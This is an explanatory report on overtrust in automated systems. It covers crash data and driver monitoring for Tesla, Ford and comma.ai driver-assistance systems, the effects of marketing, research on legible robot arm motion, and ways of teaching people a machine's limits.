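Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, which was the source of 83% of its reports. Ford's data programmes didn't transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned about one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes from a message board and about the other from the NTSB, days or weeks later. The NTSB concludes that many crashes are probably missing from the database. Automatic reporting may not explain all of Tesla's higher total, because the other 17% of its reports still come to about 415, over four times the next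 manufacturer's total. Tesla owners may also use driver assistance for many more miles. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate a crash rate from the reports.

The reports are also ambiguous about what was controlling the car. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out that a comma device can be powered on without openpilot controlling the car. In the FSD investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began, which could include crashes where the driver had already taken over. According to Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026), after a Tesla crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, the company reported that driver assistance had been engaged but redacted parts of its data, so the public can't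 see all the details.

Researchers could learn little about drivers' trust from even a complete record of crashes. Suppose careful drivers have one crash per million miles. If 10% of drivers are so complacent that they have five, the overall rate is 1.4 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5). It is also 1.4 if 40% of drivers are mildly complacent and have two (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2). A regulator would want to stop the complacent 10% in the first case and redesign the system for everybody in the second, but couldn't tell the two cases apart from the crash rate. Crash reports also omit drivers who looked away and were lucky enough not to crash. To measure overtrust, researchers need to know what drivers expect and where they look on trips that end safely.

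### Do safeguards restore attention?

The oldest common safeguard checks whether the driver is turning the steering wheel slightly, as a resting hand does. This is a poor test of attention. On the trip that ended in a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. More frequent warnings get hands back on the wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, and some drivers have attached a weight to it instead of holding it.

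To study how people respond to these warnings, the insurance institute recorded 14 drivers using Autopilot. The NTSB reports that they received a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders were very effective at changing what drivers did, but that making them more attentive would take better safeguards. Drivers can learn how long they have before a warning and what they must do when it comes.

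A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is an improvement because it measures something closer to attention. BlueCruise uses one to warn drivers who have looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If that warning is only visual and has no effect, the system adds a sound three seconds later. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has stricter requirements for its top rating.

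| Behaviour | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Looking back at the road | A brief glance resets the timer | Reset takes 2 seconds |
| Holding a phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

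Under Ford's rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance at the road for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere, and never get a warning. The driver in San Antonio did something similar. In the last five seconds he looked at the car's central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road in between for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The system classed him as attentive. At 74.7 mph, the car covered about 167 metres in those five seconds, and he was watching the road for about 33 of those metres.

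He had also received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. They evidently got him to look up, because the warnings stopped, but he soon went back to the screen. The driver in Philadelphia received a warning 26 seconds before her crash. For the last five seconds the camera recorded her as looking towards the windscreen, but she was probably looking at a phone resting on top of the steering wheel. When investigators tested another Mach-E with a phone in that position, the system consistently recorded the person as looking at the windscreen.

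In these two crashes, monitoring got the drivers to comply with the system but not to pay attention again. Two crashes can't show how often that happens, since accident reports don't include drivers who avoided a crash because of a warning. Stricter rules would close the specific gaps in monitoring. The San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that added up short glances away from the road could have warned him again, unless a two-second look at the road had reset the count. Even that system couldn't detect whether a driver looking at the road was thinking about it.

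A lockout makes warnings harder to ignore by withdrawing the automation from drivers who keep triggering them. Tesla, for example, suspends access after repeated violations. But a lockout works only on behaviour that the car can detect. The Philadelphia driver could have used her phone on top of the wheel without ever being locked out. The NTSB wants a lockout that prevents or limits driving itself if the car detects that the driver is drunk. NHTSA has missed the legal deadline for requiring such technology.

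Owners can sometimes remove the safeguards, too. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports that comma.ai's device uses a camera to check for distraction and tiredness. But users can modify openpilot, and one of the fatal crashes apparently involved a third-party version called FrogPilot. 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026) reports that some third-party versions bypass safety restrictions.

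Limits on where a system runs have the advantage of not depending on the driver's attention. BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on certain mapped motorways. The NTSB approves of this restriction, but it could have been tighter. Roadworks don't switch the mode off unless they close or narrow the lanes too much, and even the function that follows speed limits lets the driver set a speed 20 mph above them. In Philadelphia, it would have allowed 65 mph in the 45 mph zone. By contrast, openpilot works on any road at up to 90 mph, although it doesn't recognise traffic lights or stop signs.

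Another possibility is to make the steering less precise. The NTSB cites research on systems that share the steering with the driver and let the car drift slightly within its lane. Drivers can feel the imprecision, which discourages them from relying too heavily on the system and keeps them more engaged. However, the car follows its lane less accurately, and the approach only helps in systems that require hands on the wheel. Manufacturers may find it hard to sell, but unlike an alarm, it gives drivers something to do before they stop paying attention.

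### Product names and advertising

Drivers form expectations of a system before they use it, partly from its name. In 2019, Eric Teoh of the insurance institute surveyed 2,005 drivers about the names of five driver assistance systems. When the name was "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Respondents were judging names, so the survey doesn't establish what owners do once they have used the systems for a while.

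An experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, introduced 90 people to the same system, calling it "AutonoDrive" for some and "DriveAssist" for others. In the first group, 42% overestimated what it could do, compared with 11% in the second. The two groups also received different training, which emphasised either the system's abilities or its limits, so the difference can't be attributed to the name alone. In the insurance institute's survey, owners of cars with General Motors' Super Cruise were the most likely to treat their system as self-driving, even though its name suggests much less capability than Tesla's does. Its hands-free operation may have influenced them more than its name.

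California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, but held off on a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the department dropped the suspension in February 2026. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving" after experts and regulators complained, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

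A company can easily change a misleading name, but the rest of its publicity can still suggest that supervision is optional. Carscoops reports that Tesla reposted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy who said FSD let him go wherever he wanted, and that Tesla described the system as "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road". The same article quotes a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and credits her car with saving a pedestrian. She may well be right, but a driver who can't see the road can't supervise the system, so the people it helps most may be the least able to correct its mistakes.

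Comma.ai promises "hands free driving for the car you already have", but tells drivers in its small print to stay alert and be ready to take over. NHTSA quotes the promise in its investigation. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining 15 marketing statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. The agency is also asking about a 2024 change that turned FSD's visibility alerts from red to yellow and removed their sound. Drivers who have learned from advertising that the car can cope with bad weather are unlikely to change their minds because of a silent yellow symbol.

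The industry seems to accept that there is a problem. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, two-thirds of whom thought advertising overstated what these systems could do. Brembo, a brake manufacturer, paid for the survey, which measured professional opinion rather than how many drivers the advertisements have misled.

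Outside the United States, some countries apply UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024. Its requirements for driver assistance include driver monitoring and limits on misleading descriptions. In June 2026, a UN forum approved further rules for automated-driving systems. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. These warnings must also work during manual driving, so they could help a driver who looks away because they wrongly believe the automation is on.

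In July 2026, while Tesla was seeking approval to offer FSD across Europe, a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against it unless Tesla removed the system's ability to break speed limits. In 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. Claims Journal reports that regulators were still considering tighter oversight in 2026. In the United States, the NTSB found no comprehensive federal guidelines for driver-assistance systems and no performance standard for driver monitoring.

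### Does driver assistance prevent crashes?

Manufacturers reply that these crashes must be weighed against the ones their systems prevent. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025. Its figure for Teslas driven without Autopilot was one per 993,000 miles, and for American drivers in general one per 702,000. By these figures, Teslas crash 84% less often per mile with Autopilot than without it.

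The dispute is about whether those miles are comparable. Suppose drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads, and the automation makes no difference. If 90% of assisted miles are on motorways, the assisted rate is 1.3 crashes per million miles. If only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, the manual rate is 3.1. The assisted rate is then 58% lower, even though the automation prevents no crashes. These proportions are invented and don't account for all of Tesla's 84%, but they show why the comparison has to separate motorways from other roads.

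Drivers also choose when to use the system, and may switch it off when traffic or weather looks difficult. The comparison with American drivers in general is also flawed because Teslas are newer than the average car and their drivers differ from the average driver. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another restraint deployed, whereas the national figure comes from police reports, which include milder crashes. However, Tesla does include crashes in which Autopilot switched off less than five seconds before the impact, so a last-moment disengagement doesn't remove a crash from the count.

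Studies of insurance claims avoid some of these problems by comparing cars with and without the feature. In 2024 the insurance institute, which had studied Nissan and BMW models, reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, cuts rear-end crashes by about half. Such studies could miss a small benefit, particularly if owners seldom use the feature. But these findings suggest that manufacturers shouldn't credit automated steering for crashes that emergency braking prevents.

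### Should carmakers skip supervised automation?

In the early 2010s, Google tested a motorway assistance system on its own employees. They had agreed to watch the road, but cameras inside the cars recorded them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. Google dropped the feature and concentrated on cars that need no driver, a project that became Waymo. Its reasoning resembles Bainbridge's argument that a system good enough to bore its supervisor, but not good enough to do without one, gives the person the job they are worst at. Guy Mangiamele, whose company AMCI Testing evaluates new cars, told reporters that Tesla's system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before getting something wrong. Most people would stop watching a system that made mistakes so rarely, even though that is still far too often to leave it unsupervised.

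Driverless cars operate in a handful of cities, whereas supervised systems are already in millions of cars. If those systems prevent some crashes by tired or distracted drivers, withdrawing them would lead to more such crashes, though it is hard to measure how many. The next level of automation, Level 3, will still need a human driver. Ford plans to launch a Level 3 system in 2028, and its drivers will have to take over on request.

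Carmakers can still offer help that falls short of hands-free driving. Emergency braking acts only when a crash is close, so it gives drivers little reason to look away. Steering assistance that requires a hand on the wheel leaves the driver some of the work. The case for skipping the supervised stage is strongest against systems that do nearly all of the driving and rely on a camera to keep the driver attentive. Anyone who sells such a system should have to show, with data from miles driven on comparable roads, that it prevents more crashes than its drivers' inattention causes.

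## How can a machine's movements show what it will do next?

A car that hasn't detected a stopped vehicle moves just like one that is about to brake for it, until the point where it should have braked, so the driver can't tell from the movement that they need to step in. A robot arm reaching for one of two cups poses a milder version of the same problem. The shortest routes to the two cups may look much alike at first, so someone working beside the robot can't tell which cup it will take until the arm has nearly arrived. If the arm swings a little to one side at the start, they know sooner. This motion cue needs no lights, speech or display, and a bystander can see it as well as the owner can.

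### Legibility and predictability

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of movement that can conflict. Movement is legible if someone who doesn't know the robot's goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement so far. It is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal expects. For example, an arm that swings out to the side as it reaches for a blue cup may puzzle the owner who asked for that cup. But the swing also shows which cup the robot is reaching for, so a helper who wasn't told can fetch whatever goes with it.

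Both definitions rest on the principle of rational action, an idea from psychology that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. If observers expect this of robots too, the most predictable path to a known goal is the most efficient one. That might be the shortest path, the smoothest, or the one that uses the least energy, depending on what observers consider efficient.

### How an observer infers the goal

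Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, turn this expectation into a model of the observer. The model treats a complete path to a goal G as less likely the more it costs:

P(path | G) ∝ e^(−C(path))

Partway through, the observer has seen only the movement from the start S to the current position Q. The arm could finish in many ways, but the model keeps only the cheapest, whose cost is V_G(Q). It then divides by e^(−V_G(S)), which represents the cheapest path for the whole journey, so that a goal doesn't seem likelier just because it is nearby. Bayes' theorem gives

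P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) · P(G) · e^−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]

where P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expression in square brackets is the size of the detour: how much more it costs to reach G by way of Q than to go there directly. A goal seems likely if the movement so far would be only a small detour on the way to it.

Suppose a robot arm starts at (0, 0) and is reaching for the right-hand of two cups, at (−1, 3) and (1, 3). An observer initially considers both cups equally likely and expects the robot to prefer short paths. If the arm moves in a straight line, it is at (0.5, 1.5) halfway. Going through that point adds no distance to the direct path to the right-hand cup but adds 0.54 to the direct path to the left-hand one, so the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.54)), or about 63%. If the arm goes through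 (1, 1.5) instead, the detour is 0.14 for the right-hand cup and 1.14 for the left-hand one. The probability rises to about 73%, and the path is about 4% longer.

The legibility score averages this probability over the movement and gives more weight to the early part:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here G* is the true goal, ξ(t) the arm's position at time t, and f(t) a weight such as T − t, where T is the total time. With T − t, the first five seconds of a ten-second movement carry 75% of the weight. The movement would score 0.82 if the observer's probability jumped from 50% to 100% after two seconds, and 0.52 if it jumped after eight.

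### Too much exaggeration

A planner that maximises this score alone can produce absurd paths. In the model, distance already travelled counts equally against every goal, so it cancels out when the observer compares them. However far the arm swings to the right, the left-hand cup remains the less likely goal. But a real observer can also conclude that the robot is broken or going somewhere else.

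Adding that possibility to the example shows what happens. Suppose the observer starts with a weight of 1 for each cup and 0.1 for "neither", and that a detour makes "neither" no less likely. (The 0.1 is invented.)

| Path passes through | Extra length | Right-hand cup, if it must be one of the two | Right-hand cup, if "neither" is possible | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5), straight | 0% | 63% | 59% | 6% |
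| (1, 1.5) | 4% | 73% | 67% | 8% |
| (2, 1.5) | 36% | 83% | 66% | 21% |
| (3, 1.5) | 85% | 85% | 38% | 56% |

In the original model, the score rises with every widening of the curve, although it never exceeds 88% at this height when path length is the quantity to be minimized. Once "neither" is a possible answer, a modest curve helps but a wide one hurts.

Dragan and Srinivasa found much the same in people. In 2013, with Lee, they had confirmed that observers could read paths with higher scores more easily, whether a moving point or a robot with arms followed them. They then limited how inefficient a path could be, and tested seven versions. Each of 297 people watched a slow, 28-second video of a point moving towards one of two goals, and stopped it when they felt sure which. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct ones scored more the earlier they came. Every path with a limit of 20 or more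 was significantly more legible than the direct path. Average legibility was highest at 40, and then levelled off up to the largest limit, 320.

The levelling off hid a problem with the most exaggerated path. People either answered at the very beginning or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle confused them, so the researchers showed another 90 people only the first half of the movement. People were more confident and accurate with the ceiling at 40 than with either the direct path or the most exaggerated one. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were also significantly more inclined to think that the point was heading for neither goal.

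The right amount of exaggeration depends on the scene. Goals that are close together need more exaggeration. With three cups in a row, the direct path to the middle one is the most legible, because a swing to either side suggests that the arm is reaching for a neighbouring cup. Near an obstacle, the planner may send the arm closer to it than people expect, since passing on the "wrong" side helps show the arm's goal. If the obstacle is a person, a safety limit has to override the legibility score.

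### Does legible movement improve teamwork?

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people work better with a legible robot, which videos can't show. In the study, 18 people filled tea orders alongside a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with three versions of the robot: one that moved legibly, one that moved predictably and one that moved "functionally", meaning that it reached the cup and avoided collisions but might twist and turn on the way. All the movements took the same time, so the legible robot couldn't benefit from being quicker. The main test was the third order, in which the cups were close together and far from the robot.

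Predictable movement made coordination significantly easier than functional movement, and legible movement worked better still. In one set of photographs taken at the same point in the reach, the participant leans back and waits during the functional movement, is still waiting during the predictable one, and is already working during the legible one. Some participants thought the robot was searching for something or trying to deceive them when it moved functionally. However, the comparison put functional movement at a disadvantage, because the researchers generated several functional paths and picked the least legible. The comparison between legible and predictable movement doesn't have this problem, but it is still based on 18 people and one tabletop task.

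In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that predictable and legible movement also raised people's ratings of trust and comfort. Other studies have found that legible movement makes people feel safer. But a person who stands closer to a robot because they feel comfortable may be more exposed to harm when it fails.

### Does it help people correct mistakes?

An observer who knows the goal early should have more time to stop a mistake. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Sixty people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour, and could take hold of the arm and guide it at any time. Without correction, the robot's plan would have succeeded 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% for the other half.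 The arm moved legibly, predictably or "illegibly", which meant heading at first towards holes it wasn't going to use. To make participants try hard, the researchers falsely told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that its successes would earn them more money. Everyone received the maximum payment.

Legibility had no detectable effect on how accurately people judged when to step in, and there was no evidence that it led them to step in sooner. The robot's competence had a large effect, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted.

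| | Competent robot (75% success) | Incompetent robot (25% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned mistakes per person | 16 | 48 |
| Mistakes that people failed to correct | 2.8% (about 0.4 per person) | 11.3% (about 5.4) |
| Sound movements that people corrected | 9.8% (about 4.7 per person) | 2.0% (about 0.3) |

People also stepped in earlier with the competent robot. When it moved legibly, they corrected it after 13.6 seconds on average, with 16% of the path left. They corrected the incompetent robot after 14.8 seconds, with 4% left. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a robot that usually succeeds and step in at any sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

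People watched the better robot more strictly, but this is weak evidence against complacency, because people have no reason to stop watching a robot that goes wrong one time in four. The drivers who looked away from the road were using automation that might go hundreds of miles without an error.

The evidence that legibility didn't help is weaker than the evidence that competence had an effect. Only 20 people saw each kind of movement, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. The type of mistake may also explain the result. In half of the mistakes, the arm put the shape down near the correct hole but not in it. A movement that clearly shows the arm is heading for the red hole doesn't help people notice that the shape will land two centimetres to the left.

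### Comparing methods, and adding clutter

Engineers have proposed many ways to generate legible movement. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) compared ten of them, and a method by Bodden and colleagues performed best. It assumes that people expect a robot to be reaching for the object nearest its gripper and to slow down as it gets close. An arm using this method tends to stay high until it is over its target and then descend. The comparison used simulated scenes with three widely spaced objects, and most kitchens are more crowded than that.

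Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, tested a version of Bodden's method on real robots. Forty people watched an arm reach for one of five objects in a row, or one of 20 crowded together on a table. The arm paused partway, and people ranked their five best guesses at the target. The researchers also tested their own planner, which treats the target as attracting the gripper and every other object as repelling it.

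With five objects, the two planners did equally well. With 20, guesses were significantly further from the target under both. The new planner did better than Bodden's with 20 objects, especially in the first part of the movement, but even then people were often unsure. Some of the decline must come from having more objects to choose from, since a random guess is right 20% of the time with five objects and 5% with 20. The pauses may also have made guessing harder, as many participants found them confusing.

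The methods tied on the tidy table but differed on the cluttered one. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues conclude that a method's performance in a simple scene doesn't predict its performance in a crowded one, and that methods which did poorly in tidy tests might deserve another try. A manufacturer would therefore need to test its robot in rooms like its customers'. Many participants asked for smoother movement and straight lines, and some disliked the way the arm hovered under Bodden's method.

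### Controllers that learn to be legible

The planners above calculate a path from explicit rules. Many newer robots learn to move from recorded demonstrations, often with a diffusion model. The model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until the path resembles the demonstrated ones. If the demonstrations include both direct and roundabout routes, the robot will produce both, whether or not anyone needs the extra clarity of a roundabout route.

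A 2024 controller called Legibility Diffuser pushes the path away from the wrong goal as it removes noise. It always exaggerates, which wastes time when the goal is already obvious. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, made the amount of exaggeration adjustable. They generated a wide variety of curved paths, ranked them by how clearly each one pointed to its goal, and labelled them from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). One diffusion model learned to draw a path for any requested label, and another learned to turn that path into the robot's actions.

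In a simulated task with a robot arm and two blocks, this controller at its highest setting scored 3.88 for keeping away from the wrong block, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser and 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion controller. All three reached the right block every time. Shi and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous settings could be useful against an adversary. Those settings could also mislead a bystander, who cannot tell which setting the robot is using.

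In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion controller on 200 demonstrations. Without changing the controller, they then added two small networks, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before moving, the robot checks whether another object lies within an ellipse drawn around the route to its target. If one does, the first network steers the controller towards a more expressive path. Otherwise, the second steers it towards a direct one.

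Their results for reaching towards blocks show the trade-off. Separation measures distance from the wrong block, and efficiency is higher for shorter paths. Both are scaled to the range in the demonstrations.

| Controller | Ambiguous scene: separation / efficiency | Clear scene: separation / efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion controller | 0.52 / 0.67 | 0.43 / 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 / 0.13 | 0.67 / 0.31 |
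| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.80 |

The adaptive controller exaggerates its movements only in scenes that require it, and more than 98% of them reached the goal. It also ran on a real arm, but planning took about five seconds, which is a long time when someone is moving nearby.

Neither study tested whether people found the movements clearer. The scores are geometric and rise with distance from the wrong goal, even if the machine seems broken. The 2013 experiments found that people become confused when a path strays too far, so a controller could raise its score while its movements became harder to understand. Both teams say tests with people should come next.

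### Where the observer stands, and what they think is possible

The model of the observer also assumes they can see everything. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that real people watch from one place, which affects how the movement looks to them. In the earlier example, someone sitting far to the right, level with the cups, would see one cup behind the other. The arm's swing to the right would be towards them, which is hard to judge. In a flat image of the scene from their chair, the two cups are in the same place, so their estimate stays at 50% for each cup however the arm moves sideways.

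*SLOT-V* (2022) describes one remedy, which is to project the path and the goals onto the observer's view and calculate legibility there. The robot then has to know where the observer is. With several people around a table, a swing that is obvious to one may be invisible to another. Faria and colleagues proposed in 2021 to choose the path that works best for the group, which can still leave one person with a poor view, such as a child on the floor at home.

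The robot also needs a list of the goals people have in mind. Both diffusion controllers chose between known objects on a table or known places in a room. A household robot crossing a kitchen might be going to the sink, the fridge, the door or its charger, or getting out of the way. If it exaggerates its movement to rule out the sink, someone wondering only about the fridge and the door may learn nothing or draw the wrong conclusion.

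Finally, the model needs a measure of how efficient people consider a movement to be. Path length is a reasonable guess for a point on a screen. The right measure is much less clear for an arm with seven joints, and people disagree about what efficient robot movement looks like. Pagliarani and colleagues propose learning people's expectations from data. People would demonstrate the movements they expect, and a statistical model would then favour those during which observers don't step in.

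The results on corrections complicate this proposal. People did not correct 11.3% of an incompetent robot's mistakes, and they interrupted 9.8% of a competent robot's correct movements. Whether someone steps in therefore depends on their opinion of the robot as well as its movements. A model that ignored this would learn that incompetent robots move more predictably than competent ones.

### A clear goal is not a capable robot

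Legible movement shows which cup a robot is reaching for, but not whether the robot will drop it. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a legible goal doesn't guarantee predictable movement. An arm that is plainly going for the blue cup can still jerk when it changes its plan, and a pause might mean it is being careful, giving way, replanning or failing. They recommend that a robot's fallback movements be simple and easy to recognise, and that it move more predictably when it is less certain.

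People may still trust a legible robot more in general. In the tea experiment, participants who found the legible movement easier to work with also rated it as closer to what they had expected, although by design it was less predictable. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a task that didn't require people to infer the goal, people rated the predictable movement as more predictable. A good impression of one quality had apparently improved the tea participants' rating of another, and it could also make people think a robot is more capable.

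Some of the extra trust is warranted, because a robot whose goal is clear is a better partner for filling tea orders. But suppose the owner of our home robot correctly expected 60% of its handovers to succeed, and legible movement raised that expectation to 75%. The robot would drop as many cups as before, so the owner would now overtrust it by 15 percentage points. An engineer who measured only trust would record this as an improvement.

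### Movement that expresses inability

Movement can also show what a robot cannot do. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes a robot gripping a cup too heavy to lift. If the robot just stops, someone watching may not know what it was trying to do, or may think its battery has run out. The paper's method instead has the robot show its attempt by raising its elbow while its gripper stays on the cup, as if straining to lift.

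To work out such an attempt, the robot compares the movement its gripper would have made with the movements its elbow, shoulder and base can still make. For each of these parts, the planner tries to make the following cost as low as possible:

d = −|m| · |g| · (cos θ)^k

Here m is the movement of the part, g is the movement the gripper would have made, and θ is the angle between them. A larger movement in the right direction lowers the cost, so the planner favors attempts big enough to notice. Raising k makes direction matter more. With k = 3, the value used in the studies, an elbow moving 60 degrees off course counts only an eighth as much as one moving in the right direction. The planner also keeps the movement smooth and avoids collisions.

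Two more obvious methods worked less well. Copying the joint angles of a successful lift lowered the elbow, which looked nothing like lifting. Moving each part of the robot as it would have moved in a successful push made the robot swing to the left. Preliminary studies with 60 people each found that the attempt was clearest when the robot strained quickly, relaxed at a moderate speed, and did this three times.

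In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting the cup, opening a locked cabinet or pushing an immovable shelf. Half saw the expressive attempts, and the rest saw the robot repeat the action that had failed. When they ranked four possible goals, 95% of the first group put the correct one first, compared with 60% of the second. The cause of the failure was harder to convey. Among five possible causes, the true one had an average rank of 1.98 with the expressive attempts and 3.02 without. Some of the remaining confusion is harmless, because one of the alternatives, that the robot wasn't strong enough, is nearly the same as the cup being too heavy.

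After seeing both versions, people also rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to work with it again, even though both robots had failed at the same task. If people trusted the expressive one more because they now knew which cups to keep away from it, their trust may have become better calibrated. If they simply liked it more, this is the same problem as before. Kwon and colleagues hoped that people would predict more accurately what the robot could do in other tasks, but they didn't ask participants for such predictions. A follow-up study could show people a range of cups and ask which ones the robot could lift.

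The method covers only failures in which the gripper can't move any further. The robot must also detect that it is stuck, and then needs between half a second and a few seconds to work out how to show what it was attempting. The method can't express a poor grasp or a failure of perception, and an arm that doesn't detect that it has misjudged a cup can't show the error. Our home robot's main weakness is this kind of undetected error. When it mistakes a knock from below for a hand and lets go of a mug, its movement looks just like a successful handover until the mug falls.

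## What should a machine tell people about its limits and intentions?

A home robot can't use its movements to warn its owner about a mistake it hasn't detected, but its maker can warn the owner about such mistakes before they first use the robot. For example, an owner who knows that an upward knock opens the gripper can keep a hand under a mug the robot is holding.

People get messages about a machine's limits before they use it. During use, the machine can also announce what it is about to do and how sure it is of succeeding. Designers have to test each kind of message separately, because an owner may forget a warning about knocks, and a robot that announces "handing over" may be completely sure and still be wrong.

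### Teaching the limits before use

Wischnewski and colleagues' survey mentions an experiment in which teaching people a car's limits reduced accidents yet raised trust. The original paper, *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018), shows how both could happen. The experiment put people in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car that met five hazards on each run, such as a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction. A weak version of the car could handle one of the five hazards, and a strong version could handle four. People held an emergency stop button and were supposed to press it only when they thought the car would fail.

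Before the second run, a researcher read people an explanation of the car's limits that included reasons as well as rules. The researcher told them that the supplier had saved money on the camera, that cheap cameras lose detail in fog, and that low sun can wash out the picture. Someone who understands these reasons can predict failures that the explanation didn't list.

| Average per person | Weak car, before and after the explanation | Strong car, before and after |
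|---|---|---|
| Trust in the car | 32.4% → 65.4% | 54.2% → 70.5% |
| Accidents per run | 1.00 → 0.38 | 0.58 → 0.42 |
| Unnecessary stops per run | 0.47 → 2.67 | 1.73 → 1.36 |

Trust seems to have become less well calibrated. The cars' success rates differed by 60 percentage points, but the gap in trust between them shrank from 22 points to 5. However, the researchers had told people that trusting the system meant believing that it "does what it says on the box". Once people had heard about the cheap camera, they had reason to expect much less, and even the weak car could meet that expectation. They also became more cautious, stopping the weak car more often both when it needed stopping and when it didn't.

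Part of that change comes from the design of the experiment. A crash ended the run, and all 21 people in the weak car crashed on their first run, so they had less time to make unnecessary stops. They had also met the same kinds of hazards before hearing the explanation, so practice may account for some of the fall in accidents. Trust didn't rise in a control group that heard no explanation, but its members switched cars between runs, so their results can't show how much people learn from riding in the same car twice. For the strong car, the changes in accidents and unnecessary stops weren't statistically significant.

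A demonstration can make a limit easier to remember. In another simulator experiment, some drivers learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces could interfere with the car's sensors, and practised with a malfunction in which the car pulled over safely. When a malfunction came later, their average trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67 on a seven-point scale. Among drivers without this preparation, it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered. The groups had only 11 or 12 people each. Across the whole experiment, the warning didn't significantly lower initial trust, which may reassure manufacturers who fear that disclosing limits puts customers off. Steady trust was reasonable here because the car dealt with its malfunction safely, but it would have been a bad sign if the car had hit something.

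The home robot's maker could do the same with an empty plastic beaker. The owner knocks it from below, the gripper opens, and the beaker falls on the floor. This takes a few seconds and doesn't depend on anyone reading the manual. Khastgir and colleagues point out that people seldom do, and suggest short videos or a virtual tour at the dealership. None of these methods helps if the maker leaves out the limit that matters, as Ford's manual did with stopped vehicles at motorway speeds.

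### Saying what the machine is doing, and why

Most of the remaining accidents in the campus experiment happened because people pressed the button too late. They knew what the car was bad at but didn't know what it was about to do, and some complained that it gave no warnings.

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided the information a machine can give about itself into three levels of agent transparency. Level 1 covers the machine's goal and current action, level 2 its reasons, and level 3 what it expects to happen, including how uncertain that is. A tea-carrying robot might announce that it is bringing the mug (level 1), that it is going round the table because a chair blocks the way (level 2), and that it will arrive in ten seconds but may spill some tea at the edge of the carpet (level 3). The levels correspond to the usual account of situation awareness,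 in which people perceive what is there, understand it and predict what will happen next. They don't specify how much of this information a busy person can use.

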